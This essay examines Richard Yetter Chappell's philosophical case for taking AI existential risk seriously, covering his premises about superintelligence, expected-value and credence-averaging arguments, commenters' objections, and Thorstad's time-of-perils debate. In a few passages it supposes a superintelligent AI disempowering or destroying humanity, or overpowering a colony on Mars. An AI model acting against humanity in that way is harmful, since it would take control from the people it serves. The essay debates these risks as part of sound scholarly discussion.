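# Richard Yetter Chappell's case for taking AI existential risk seriously

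## What is Chappell's argument for worrying about AI?

Richard Yetter Chappell is a moral philosopher at the University of Miami. They co-edit utilitarianism.net, an online textbook on the view that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, and write a blog called Good Thoughts. Chappell received a PhD from Princeton in 2012 and wrote *Parfit's Ethics*, according to *Our Purpose*, the textbook's page about its authors (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill).

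Chappell makes his case for taking the dangers of advanced AI seriously in three posts. The earlier *X-Risk Agnosticism* covers catastrophes of every kind, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (October 2025) is about a mistake people make when they reason with probabilities. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (8 January 2026) is a short numbered argument about AI alone. Chappell calls it "ultra-minimal" and intends it to work even for readers who think a disaster is unlikely.

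### The terms

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. A credence is a person's confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. Chappell has a credence of about 1% in an existential catastrophe this century and considers anything from 0.1% to 5% reasonable.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of losing 10,000 lives and a 99% chance of losing none has an expected loss of 100 lives (0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 0). By this measure, the gamble is as bad as losing 100 lives for certain, even though it will almost certainly kill no one.

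Chappell's basic argument does not depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly to what we should do now. Many arguments about existential risk do rely on it, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. But in *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell cites work by Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman, who argue that reducing existential risk passes an ordinary cost-benefit test even if we count only people already alive.

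### The premises

Chappell first claims that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far better than people at practically every intellectual task, is "just a matter of time". They argue that nothing in principle rules out the technology, and that we shouldn't assume politics or society will stop it by default. They also make two weaker claims, that we can't be confident ASI is more than a decade away and that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years.

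The later argument relies only on the 1% figure. Chappell seems only loosely committed to the boldest claim, that ASI is "just a matter of time". In a reply to a commenter, they said that if ASI does not follow within a century of the first impressive progress, it is more likely to be unachievable altogether. This is in tension with the boldest claim but doesn't undermine the 1% figure.

The commenter, a self-described AI researcher called fergusq, disputed the 1% directly. They argued that ASI could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any one decade should start far below 1% and rise only with evidence, of which they saw almost none. In their view, today's language models cannot work out which abilities they lack and then efficiently learn them, and the only major innovation of the past decade was the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which those models are based.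 fergusq also quoted Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843, a century before the first general-purpose digital computer, against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned calculating machine could do.

Chappell answered that ASI is more likely than average in a decade that has already seen extraordinary progress, and in which a fair number of experts think more of the same could lead to ASI. On this view, Lovelace should have given her own time better odds than an average decade while still being about 99% sure that progress would soon meet an obstacle. As a rule of thumb, Chappell suggested asking whether our period would appear on a list, made at the end of history, of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before ASI. Chappell thought it "incredible" to deny that it would.

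The rule of thumb yields roughly 1% only if one assumes that ASI will eventually arrive, that it will come directly from one of those 100 periods, and that ours is as likely as any other to be that period. fergusq rejected the last assumption, replying that nobody knows which breakthroughs ASI requires and that current technology probably isn't on the path to it.

Yarrow Bouchard is even further from Chappell on timing. Bouchard often criticizes AI forecasts on the forum of the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Bouchard (2025) accepts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, is possible and will probably come someday. But in the comments Bouchard put the chance of it within a decade at "much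 less than" 0.05%, at least twenty times lower than Chappell's minimum. Bouchard's evidence included a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. One commenter, Mjreard, pointed out that someone can answer "unlikely" and still mean a chance above 10%. Another, Jason, added that this shows only that such a reading is possible. Still, the survey doesn't support an estimate as low as 0.05%.

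The forecasts cited in these discussions fit Chappell's 1% better than Bouchard's figure. Bouchard noted that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, had slipped from 2030 to 2033 during 2025, and he took this as a reason to rethink the whole idea. But someone who gives the 2033 median a weight of only one in twenty, and otherwise assumes no chance of AGI by then, still gets a 2.5% chance by that year. Under Chappell's post, the commenter David Mathers added that even Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus, who are often quoted as sceptics, seemed to expect AGI fairly soon, LeCun in about ten years and Marcus in ten to twenty. All of these dates are for AGI, and ASI could take much longer, so they support the 1% only for someone who thinks ASI might follow AGI fairly quickly.

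Chappell's second premise is that the stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would long survive the arrival of ASI. Someone can accept this and still think survival likely. The post contains little argument for the premise. *X-Risk Agnosticism* offers slightly more, noting that many AI experts are highly concerned and that earlier human-like species did not fare well once more intelligent competitors appeared. The comparison with extinct hominids is suggestive at best, since nobody designed those competitors or could test them first.

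Chappell doesn't say how much confidence is enough, and the size of the risk depends on that number. Suppose ASI has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade and, if it does arrive, humanity has a 5% chance of not surviving. The combined risk is 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is an expected loss of four million lives out of the roughly eight billion people alive.

Vasco Grilo, another commenter under Chappell's post, guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is one in ten million, and knew of no quantitative empirical model that suggested otherwise. On the same arithmetic, that is an expected loss of 800 lives. If ASI has a 1% chance of arriving in that time, Grilo's guess implies that it would cause extinction within the decade in at most one case in 100,000, which is a very confident view of a technology nobody has seen. Grilo and Chappell differ partly because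 Grilo counted only extinction within ten years, while Chappell also counts disempowerment and asks whether humanity would *long* survive. Grilo agreed that some research and precaution make sense and objected only to calling them urgent.

The third premise is for readers who don't expect a sudden leap in AI's abilities. Chappell writes that even without one, the gradual disempowerment of humanity is "a highly credible concern". The worry is that people will hand over economic and political decisions to AI step by step until they can't take them back. Chappell asserts this in a single sentence. A critic could reply that slow change gives institutions time to notice and correct course, or that the process would take too long to be a near-term risk, the only kind the next premise covers.

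That fourth premise is that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of human disempowerment or extinction, and that such risks warrant urgent investigation and spending on precautions. Chappell adds that a 1% chance that we will have technology within a decade that we can't be confident of surviving "easily qualifies". They argue that low probability alone is no reason to skip precautions when the harm would be bad enough. In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, they imagine living near a nuclear power plant whose chance of catastrophic failure in their lifetime is below one in a thousand. They would still want safety engineers there, just as they want seatbelts in cars.

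I think few people would reject that principle outright. The comparison is less secure. Engineers know what makes a reactor safer, and decades of crash data show that seatbelts work, whereas nobody has a record like that for superintelligence.

### What follows, and for whom

Chappell concludes from these premises that AI risk "warrants urgent further investigation and precautionary measures". Chappell doesn't propose a specific sum of money or law, takes no position on whether to pause AI development, and grants in a footnote that there is plenty of room to disagree about what form the response should take. The argument is aimed at people who think AI safety isn't worth discussing at all. *X-Risk Agnosticism* sets only loose limits on the effort, saying that devoting 99.9% of the world's resources to existential risk would be fanatical and devoting 0.001% would be imprudently low.

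Chappell argues that philosophers who confidently dismiss existential risk from AI must believe either that the risk is negligible, which is a factual claim, or that we may ignore a non-negligible risk, which is a claim about how to make decisions. He finds both views unreasonable. The first requires great confidence about a hard question on which informed people disagree, and the second would also justify ignoring nuclear reactor safety.

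A critic can also accept that the risk is real and that such risks matter, but deny that the proposed remedies are any good. fergusq argued this as a fallback. Effective altruists usually judge a cause by its importance, its neglectedness and its tractability (how much difference extra effort makes). fergusq argued that AI safety is not neglected, because companies, universities and governments already work on it, and not tractable, because nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not exist. Chappell replied that they did not know enough about AI safety research to comment.

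The tractability objection depends on the same factual claim that fergusq used against the 1% figure, that superintelligence requires "something else entirely" from current technology. If that claim is true, researchers may learn very little by testing present systems. But if superintelligence grows out of those systems, testing them now can teach researchers something useful, so anyone unsure of the claim should be unsure of the objection too.

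Objections about cost and harm hold up better. Under Bouchard's post, a commenter called Arepo argued that AI safety work may do net harm if it draws money from nuclear disarmament, or if it encourages an arms race with China or strikes on data centres. David T added that even a pause passed by an elected legislature could be a serious mistake if the AI it blocked would have been harmless and useful to medicine. Mjreard answered that a proper expected-value calculation already includes such harms. That is true, but someone still has to do the calculation for each measure, and a 1% chance of superintelligence isn't enough to determine the result. These objections therefore count against particular precautions. They give much less support to people who refuse to discuss the subject, since working out which measures would help is the kind of investigation Chappell wants.

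### The exchange over the "AI bubble"

A month before the basic argument appeared, Chappell had presented part of it to Bouchard. Bouchard had written that investment in AI was very probably a bubble, and that its collapse would be "a strong signal" that effective altruists had been too optimistic about AI's abilities. Bouchard hoped they would respond with some soul-searching.

In a comment the next day, 6 December 2025, Chappell asked whether Bouchard was assuming that good reasoning means picturing the likeliest future and doing what would be best in it, whatever the stakes in other possible futures. Chappell calls this error the best model fallacy and argued that such a rule would be disastrous in aviation safety or insurance. Decisions should depend on whether the chance of imminent AGI is large enough to justify precautions, and a market crash would not show that it had been too small.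 Similarly, Chappell wrote, if an election forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance and the candidate wins, that doesn't prove the forecast was bad. They welcomed public bets on AI timelines but doubted that losing one should prompt deep soul-searching.

"No, of course not," Bouchard replied. Bouchard had written about low-probability dangers for years and was complaining about standards of evidence: graphs with invented data, forecasts based on intuition, and a community that brushed off criticism. Bouchard thought a crash would give people a reason to reopen the question of AGI but would not settle it. Bouchard later pressed Chappell several times to admit misreading the post. Chappell declined, saying they had "responded entirely reasonably to the actual text" and had made no claims about what Bouchard intended.

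Bouchard's reading of the post is more accurate than Chappell's. The post never recommends ignoring unlikely disasters, and most of it is about how people in the movement handle evidence. But Chappell did phrase the point as a question, and he was right that a crash would barely affect a case based on a 1% chance.

They also disagreed about how much harm an overestimate does. Chappell wasn't sure it was much of a problem, and worried more about people who dismiss the risk. Jason replied that if the public comes to link AI safety with predictions of imminent AGI, a crash could ruin the field's credibility with the policymakers it needs to persuade. Bouchard was concerned about where money and effort go. Someone who puts the chance of AGI within a decade at 50% will give up far more for AI safety than someone who puts it at 0.1%, and may also back the wrong kind of safety research, even if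 both agree that some precaution is worthwhile.

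## How should people who cannot settle the experts' disagreement judge the risk?

Most people can't check for themselves whether advanced AI is likely to be deadly, and those who study the question disagree enormously. Chappell is in the same position and wrote *X-Risk Agnosticism*, posted on 8 June 2023, for others like this. In the post, Chappell disclaims expertise and mentions not yet having read *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk. An agnostic in Chappell's sense still puts a number on the risk, but doesn't rely entirely on one way of estimating it.

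### Four ways to estimate the risk

One way is to look at humanity's record. We have never wiped ourselves out, which suggests we probably won't this century either. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, if something has failed to happen n times in a row, the chance of it happening next time is 1/(n + 2). Our species is roughly 3,000 centuries old, so the rule gives a risk of about 0.03% for the next century, though Chappell doesn't do this calculation himself. But almost none of those centuries had nuclear weapons, and none had superintelligence. If we count only the one century with nuclear weapons, the rule gives one in three, which mostly reflects how little anyone can learn from so short a record.

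The Fermi paradox suggests a higher risk. Our galaxy seems old enough for other civilisations to have spread across it, yet astronomers see no sign of any. Perhaps some "great filter" destroys intelligent species before they get that far, and we have yet to face it. But we may already have passed the filter, for instance if life hardly ever begins, in which case the absence of other civilisations is no reason to fear for our future. The paradox also fits AI less well than other dangers, because an AI that destroyed its makers might itself spread across the galaxy, and astronomers should be able to see that too.

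People can also defer to the specialists on each danger, or weigh the arguments themselves, which Chappell calls taking the "inside view". Philosophers disagree about the inside view on AI. Cappelen and colleagues start with a two-premise argument that AI will destroy humanity and examine objections to it using a "Swiss cheese" model of risk. In this model, each safeguard has gaps, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and disaster happens only if the gaps line up. Rory Svarc of Arb Research replies that they don't show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humanity in the first place.

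A model like this can produce almost any answer, depending on the probabilities assumed. Suppose disaster would happen if four safeguards all failed. If each has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 0.01%. A layperson will struggle to tell which assumption is better.

### Spreading credence

Chappell doesn't know which method is best either, so they give each some credence, in effect taking a weighted average of the risks the methods imply. Chappell calls their own estimate of 1%, and the range of 0.1% to 5% around it, "basically made-up numbers" that they couldn't defend in any robust way. In January 2026 Chappell relied on the earlier post again without revising the overall estimate. The newer argument also uses a 1% figure, but for the chance that superintelligence arrives within a few years.

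An invented example shows how the averaging works. Suppose someone gives 60% credence to a model on which the risk is 0.01%, 30% to a model on which it is 1%, and 10% to a model on which it is 10%. Their overall estimate is:

0.6 × 0.01% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 0.006% + 0.3% + 1% ≈ 1.3%

The model this person thinks is most likely implies a risk 130 times smaller than that. Similarly, if Chappell had to guess, they would say the risk per century is so low that no existential catastrophe will ever happen, but they don't want to rely on that guess alone.

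Suppose a critic completely refutes the 10% model. The other two models had 90% of the credence between them, so we divide their combined contribution of 0.306% by 0.9 and get 0.34%. The estimate falls by about three quarters but is still about one in 300. If the critic had refuted the 1% model instead, the estimate would have risen slightly, to 1.4%, because some of the freed credence would go to the 10% model. Someone left with only the most optimistic model would still estimate the risk at one in 10,000.

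This is why Chappell doubts that any single objection could be a "universal acid" that dissolves the whole concern. They can easily imagine an argument that would lower their estimate of the risk from 1% to 0.1%, but not one that would show existential risk as a whole to be nothing to worry about.

The reasoning works better for existential risk as a whole than for AI alone. A proof that AI is harmless would not change estimates of the risk from engineered pandemics. But if superintelligence turned out to be unattainable this century, most estimates of the danger from AI would fall, whichever method produced them. fergusq makes this kind of objection in arguing that current technology is on the wrong path. Chappell can still answer that nobody should be certain of that. Someone who is 95% convinced that superintelligence isn't coming should assign AI a twentieth of the risk they would if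 they were sure it was coming.

### From a small risk to spending money

Chappell suggests that some spending is clearly worthwhile unless we can be extremely confident that disaster won't happen, perhaps putting its probability below one in a million. The stakes are much higher than in Chappell's reactor analogy because a global catastrophe would kill far more people than one accident. Chappell also guesses that a person is roughly as likely to die in a global catastrophe as in a car accident.

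Thornley and Shulman count only people now alive and use the ordinary cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to road safety, which treats a small cut in many people's risk of death as a number of lives saved. To illustrate with round numbers that are not theirs, the government of a country of 300 million people might pay up to $10 million to save one life, roughly what American agencies allow. A programme that cuts the risk of everyone dying by one in 10,000 would save 30,000 lives in expectation, so it would be worth up to $300 billion. If the risk is only one in a million, removing it would save 300 lives in expectation and be worth at most $3 billion.

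The calculation covers only catastrophes that kill people, but an existential catastrophe could leave everyone alive under a permanent tyranny. It also depends on how far a programme reduces the risk. If money can't reduce a large risk, the calculation justifies no spending beyond research into whether anything could. Counting only people now alive limits the spending it can justify, so nobody can use this argument to demand nearly everything we have for the sake of trillions of people who might live later.

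Chappell also wants to avoid that demand, and sees the common-sense rejection of fanaticism (letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do) as a sensible reluctance to commit all our resources to one thing. But Chappell's two limits, 0.001% and 99.9% of the world's resources, are very far apart. If "resources" means yearly economic output, the lower limit is only about a billion dollars a year. An agnostic could accept everything in the post and still think the world already spends enough.

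### What the experts estimate

Chappell's numbers are lower than those of many specialists. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk*, a web page that argues for a risk above 10%, reports a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 AI researchers. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, and their mean was 14.4%. A mean so far above the median implies that a minority gave very high estimates.

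| Estimate by | Danger | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (2020) | All existential catastrophes | About a century | 1 in 6 |
| Chappell (2023) | All existential catastrophes | This century | About 1% |
| Grilo (2026) | Human extinction | Ten years | 1 in 10 million |
| Ord (2020) | Unaligned AI only | About a century | 1 in 10 |
| AI researchers (2023 survey) | AI only: extinction or severe disempowerment | About a century | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |

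The researchers' median for AI alone is at the top of the range that Chappell finds reasonable for all dangers together. So Chappell has given their view only some weight, and has used more optimistic models to lower the result a long way.

The figures are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes and periods. Even if we multiply Grilo's figure by ten to cover a century, it is one in a million, still a ten-thousandth of Chappell's. The specialists' figures also date from 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and researchers who answered 5% might answer very differently now.

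### Whose views should count?

Chappell gives weight to "reasonable-seeming models", which leaves open what makes a model reasonable. Commenters repeatedly raised this question under his January 2026 post. The commenter fergusq refused to be moved by the fact that intelligent people are worried, and wanted to judge their arguments instead. David Mathers answered that this is a mistake for anyone who wants accurate credences, because we know we sometimes misjudge arguments and should keep some credence in the possibility that we have misjudged these. Someone can disagree with an expert overall and still move part of the way towards the expert's view.

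Yarrow Bouchard agreed that this is right when the experts are climate scientists, but pointed out that people use the same appeal to humility to defend belief in alien visitors. Bouchard also asked whether everyone must give the Hindu picture of the universe more than a 1% chance, since about 1.2 billion people are Hindus, far more than believe in near-term AGI, and the stakes are also very large if Hinduism is true. Mathers replied that supernatural claims conflict fairly directly with science, while a forecast of advanced AI does not. That's a good answer to the comparison, but Mathers had to judge the claims themselves to reach it, because counting believers would not have been enough.

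Counting worried experts can also mislead if their views are not independent. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a pessimistic model is right, and that each expert is twice as likely to be worried if the model is right as if it is wrong. Ten worried experts who reached their views separately multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which makes the model about as likely to be right as wrong. If nine of them copied the tenth, the odds only double, to about 1 in 500. If the reader heard from these ten *because* they were worried, and would have found ten such people whether or not the model was right, their worry is no evidence.

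Something like this surely happens with AI. People who think the danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it, and a field full of them will probably find more arguments for danger than for safety. Bouchard also distrusts the community around LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk, because Bouchard thinks it has a record of extreme and false beliefs. Mathers said they meant people outside that community, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%.

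fergusq thought Hinton and Bengio would be more credible if they presented better evidence. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, which they wrote with many others, describes an "evidence dilemma": governments may have to act on limited evidence because waiting for more could leave them unprepared. fergusq took this as an admission that its authors have no strong evidence.

Money also distorts opinion. fergusq argued that AI companies must keep saying that AGI is close or risk bankruptcy. Mathers agreed that they have an incentive to exaggerate, but thought investors' willingness to risk huge sums was still some sign of real progress. fergusq, however, had met many investors and managers who didn't understand the technology they were paying for. This dispute is mostly about timing. A company gains from telling investors that powerful AI is near, but less obviously from telling them that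 its product might kill them. So commercial hype is a better reason to distrust short timelines than warnings of catastrophe.

A commenter on *X-Risk Agnosticism* noted that people tend either to exaggerate small probabilities or to ignore them completely, which tempts anyone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously to push their guesses a little higher. If experts do this, readers who defer to them will unknowingly adopt the exaggeration.

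All of this is a reason to give the worried experts less weight, but giving them none would require being sure that bias explains all of their concern. In the invented example above, cutting the credence in the model with the highest risk from 10% to 1%, and dividing the rest among the other models in the same proportions as before, lowers the overall risk estimate from 1.3% to 0.44%.

Chappell wrote that, when choosing which causes to investigate, in practice they mostly "defer to people I at least vaguely trust" who have looked into the area more deeply. That's a sensible way to save time, but people tend to trust those who share their outlook, so someone who belongs to a movement that worries about AI will probably defer to people who worry about AI.

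### Anti-Richard

In a different debate, Chappell faced the question of why anyone should trust *their* judgement. In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Chappell argues against cluelessness, the view that we have no reason to expect an act's long-run effects to be good on balance rather than bad. For example, they say we can reasonably expect starting a nuclear war to be bad overall.

A commenter imagined an opponent called Anti-Richard, who has considered the same questions and whose best guess is that starting a nuclear war would be good. He reasons that the survivors might build a more peaceful world, or that aliens with better values might take our place if we died out. The commenter asked why anyone should trust Richard over Anti-Richard, or either of them over a coin flip.

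Chappell replied that this was "asking for a procedural answer to a substantive question". No neutral rule favours Richard, just as none proves that the future will resemble the past to someone who expects the opposite. We can only look at what each side claims and judge which is more credible. Chappell thinks we would have almost no beliefs left if we gave up every belief we couldn't prove to a determined sceptic.

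Anthony DiGiovanni, whose argument for cluelessness Chappell was answering, thinks any precise figure is arbitrary when we are this uncertain. Chappell replies that one credence could be the best supported even if we lack a good *procedure* for choosing it. That would apply to the 60%, 30% and 10% in the example above, and to Chappell's own 1%. His reply explains how a made-up number could be reasonable, but not how to tell whether his 1% is.

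Chappell's advice to use our own judgement and stop worrying about Anti-Richard is mostly compatible with the advice in *X-Risk Agnosticism* to be modest and give weight to views we can't rule out, although the two seem to conflict at first. Anti-Richard is imaginary, and that someone *could* hold a view is no evidence for it. But thousands of real researchers have thought about AI, and that many of them are worried is some evidence that there is something to worry about. Spreading credence also takes judgement, because someone has to decide which models to include and how much weight to give each one.

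However, modesty alone can't show that a confident sceptic is wrong. Grilo could say that they have looked at the gloomy models, judged them hardly credible and given them almost no weight, as Chappell did with Anti-Richard. Chappell partly allows for this, granting that people who know the subject better may reasonably hold a more extreme credence in either direction. To persuade a confident sceptic, Chappell would need to argue about AI itself, which *X-Risk Agnosticism* does very little. The post is much more useful to readers who have no settled view of the technology and had taken their uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

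## Does showing that a high-stakes scenario is unlikely refute the case?

Chappell's basic argument depends only on the chance that AI or something else wipes us out. The longtermist case, that preventing extinction matters far more than relieving poverty, also depends on the chance that humanity would go on to have a vast future if it survived. Someone who thinks a catastrophe likely can still think that future very unlikely.

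### Thorstad's argument

The philosopher David Thorstad questions the assumption that humanity has a vast future ahead in *High risk, low reward*, a paper in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk this century is very high, say 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad argues that these beliefs are in tension. If every century is as dangerous as ours, humanity will probably die out soon even if it survives this one, so averting one catastrophe adds little time to humanity's future.

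Thorstad begins with a Simple Model, which comes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and our efforts change only this century's risk. The expected value of the future is then:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future's expected value is only four centuries' worth. Now suppose we cut this century's risk, r, by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, and surviving it is worth v/r in expectation, where v is the value of one century. Multiplying the two cancels r, so the expected gain is fv.

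So cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century of human life, and eliminating it is worth one century, whether the risk was 20% or Chappell's 1%. These gains are large but not astronomical, and Thorstad accepts that some precautions may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is worth less than five times the value of the present century. If every century has the same value, even cutting the risk by a tenth in all of them would add only five-ninths of one century's value. To reach a much higher value, a pessimist needs the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level and stay there if we survive. The idea is often credited to the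 astronomer Carl Sagan.

The figures below, from *High risk, low reward*, assume that the risk is 20% per century until the danger passes. They show the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

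Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do, so you might as well enjoy the time you have.

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting lasting safety are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how this would reduce the risk so much so quickly. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, richer societies care less about extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments, but objects that the worst dangers come from new technology rather than consumption, and that real societies may not spend as wisely as the model assumes. Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts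 all natural risks over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk as a whole. A hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth could probably also defeat a colony on Mars.

In *X-Risk Agnosticism*, Chappell suggests two routes to lasting safety. Humanity might spread so widely through space that a disaster in one region couldn't reach the others before they had expanded further. Or well-aligned AI might strengthen our defences more than it strengthens the threats.

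Thorstad grants that distances of many light years could protect our remote descendants, but thinks humanity won't spread that far for many millennia. At an existential risk of 20% per century, humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting even 20 centuries. Chappell replies that nobody should be so confident about the limits of technology over the next two millennia. His lower estimate of the risk also supports his reply, because at 1% per century the chance of lasting 20 centuries is 82%.

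Thorstad doesn't address the possibility that AI could end the time of perils. He sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many hard questions for one paper. That is reasonable in a paper about existential risk in general, but it leaves a large gap for anyone who uses his argument against worrying about AI, since AI is one of the main things that might end that period.

### Ruling high stakes in

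In *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), Chappell argues that even if Thorstad is right to doubt the time of perils, this doesn't show that the stakes are low.

The argument builds on a 2010 paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who argue that an estimate of a very small probability may be "dwarfed by the chance that the argument itself is flawed". In an invented example, a calculation puts the chance that an experiment destroys the world at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000 when the calculation is wrong, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure.

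Chappell applies the same reasoning to the value of the future. Suppose we give 99% credence to a model on which the future is worth 1 and 1% to a model on which it is worth 1,000,000. The expected value is:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 ≈ 10,001

Suppose the likeliest model gives an answer of 1 and a high-stakes model gives 1 million. With 99% credence in the likeliest model, the expected value is about 10,001, so someone who looked only at that model would be wrong by a factor of about 10,000. Even with 99.9% credence in it, the expected value is about 1,001. But if our credence in the high-stakes model falls to one in 100 million, the expected value is only about 1.01. The two models contribute about equally when our credence in the high-stakes one is one in a million. So a critic has to show that the high-stakes model is unlikely enough to offset its stakes, not merely that it is unlikely.

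By Thorstad's formula, if the risk stays at 20% per century forever, cutting this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, is worth 0.1 centuries. Suppose we give 1% credence to a two-century time of perils followed by a risk of 0.01% per century. That adds 1.6 centuries, which is much more than 0.1 but not astronomical. If the later risk is one in a billion per century instead, the same 1% credence adds 160,000 centuries. So the longtermist needs some credence that the danger will pass both soon and almost completely, which is a stronger claim than that it will pass.

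Chappell thinks the principle also supports causes other than reducing existential risk. The economist Tyler Cowen argues for economic growth on the grounds that its benefits compound over a very long time. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden show that in standard population models, saving a life and adding enough capital to support it can permanently increase the population. Chappell doubts that growth can matter for so long, and Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking their own figures at face value, but Chappell would give both ideas some credence. This makes the principle less useful for choosing between causes, because if several have a small chance of enormous value, we still have to compare those chances.

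### The best model fallacy

Chappell accuses Thorstad of the best model fallacy, which is judging expected value by the most likely model alone. He relies on an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and concluded that pessimism about risk may count *against* the overwhelming importance of reducing it. A hypothesis that is probably false can still have a 1% or 10% chance of being true. In the later version, Thorstad writes that the hypothesis is "not well supported" and that the arguments for it are "inconclusive", but he still doesn't say how improbable it would have to be for his conclusion to hold.

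Thorstad replied that this was deliberate. He wrote that academic readers already know that uncertainty matters, and that the paper didn't contain enough evidence to support a particular probability, so referees would have made him remove any he gave. By calling the arguments inconclusive, he meant to let readers "make up their own minds" about how badly they fail. He added that philosophers should discuss their real disagreements about probabilities and values instead of accusing each other of mistakes in multiplication.

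That explains why the paper contains no number, but Thorstad could have said how low the probability has to be without estimating it. One commenter who had defended him reread the paper and conceded that it doesn't make this clear, but still doubted that Thorstad had misunderstood the point. Chappell is right about the gap in the text. But Thorstad's criticisms still matter, because each failed argument for the time of perils hypothesis is a reason to lower our credence in it, which lowers the expected value.

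Chappell makes the same criticism of the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. *Longtermism Contra Schwitzgebel* (2022) responds to a piece in which Schwitzgebel supposed that generations with technology like ours or better face an existential risk of perhaps one in 100 per century. A million years is 10,000 centuries, so at that rate humanity's chance of lasting that long is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But suppose we give 1% credence to a model on which the risk soon falls low enough to give us an even chance of lasting a million years. Our overall chance is then about 0.5%, and the first model contributes almost nothing to it.

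Schwitzgebel (2025) makes a broader claim, the Negligibility Argument, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*. According to this argument, even if we could tell that an act was likelier to do good than harm a billion years from now, its chance of doing good would be negligible because probabilities compound over time. Chappell objects that this too relies on a single constant probability. But an act can affect people a billion years from now only if humanity survives *and* its effect lasts. Schwitzgebel's argument is easiest to escape when the act prevents extinction, because extinction is permanent, and much harder to escape for something like a new law, which later generations can repeal.

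### How Tarsney handles the uncertainty

Chappell prefers Christian Tarsney's approach in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. Tarsney also starts with constant risks, but then asks how much it matters if we are unsure of them.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, a deliberately low guess. The value of that work depends mainly on how likely later events are to cancel the benefit, such as our going extinct anyway or the rise of another civilisation that would have taken our place. If our descendants settle the stars, the existential risk work is better as long as the chance of such an event is below about 1.3% per century. If they stay in our solar system, the chance has to be below about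 one in a million per century, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

Tarsney calculates that the existential risk work can be worth more than the health programmes even if we think we will probably never leave the solar system. Suppose we give a one in 1,000 chance to settling the stars and, if we do, a one in 1,000 chance to having no more than one cancelling event per million years on average. Then the existential risk work is worth at least 47 times as much as the health programmes.

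Tarsney is uneasy about this result because most of the value could come from a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less, and relying on that looks like fanaticism. With more optimistic estimates, the probability might be nearer 10⁻⁸. Readers also disagree enormously about the credences. Some of Tarsney's calculations include a scenario in which computers powered by whole stars run vast numbers of happy minds. Tarsney thought the probability of this scenario, given that we settle the stars, should be at least one in a million, while an anonymous reviewer suggested that it might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney found that overconfident but admitted that the evidence doesn't resolve the disagreement.

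### Does a vast future require absurdly small risks?

A commenter under Chappell's post, tobycrisford, argued that the charge of overconfidence can be made against either side. Suppose Person A gives the time of perils hypothesis 10% credence and Person B gives it 10⁻²⁰. B sounds wildly overconfident. But humanity has a good chance of a vast future only if the risk in almost every later century is minute. If we ask A how likely humanity is to die out in the 50th century, assuming it gets that far, A has to give a tiny probability and sounds overconfident too.

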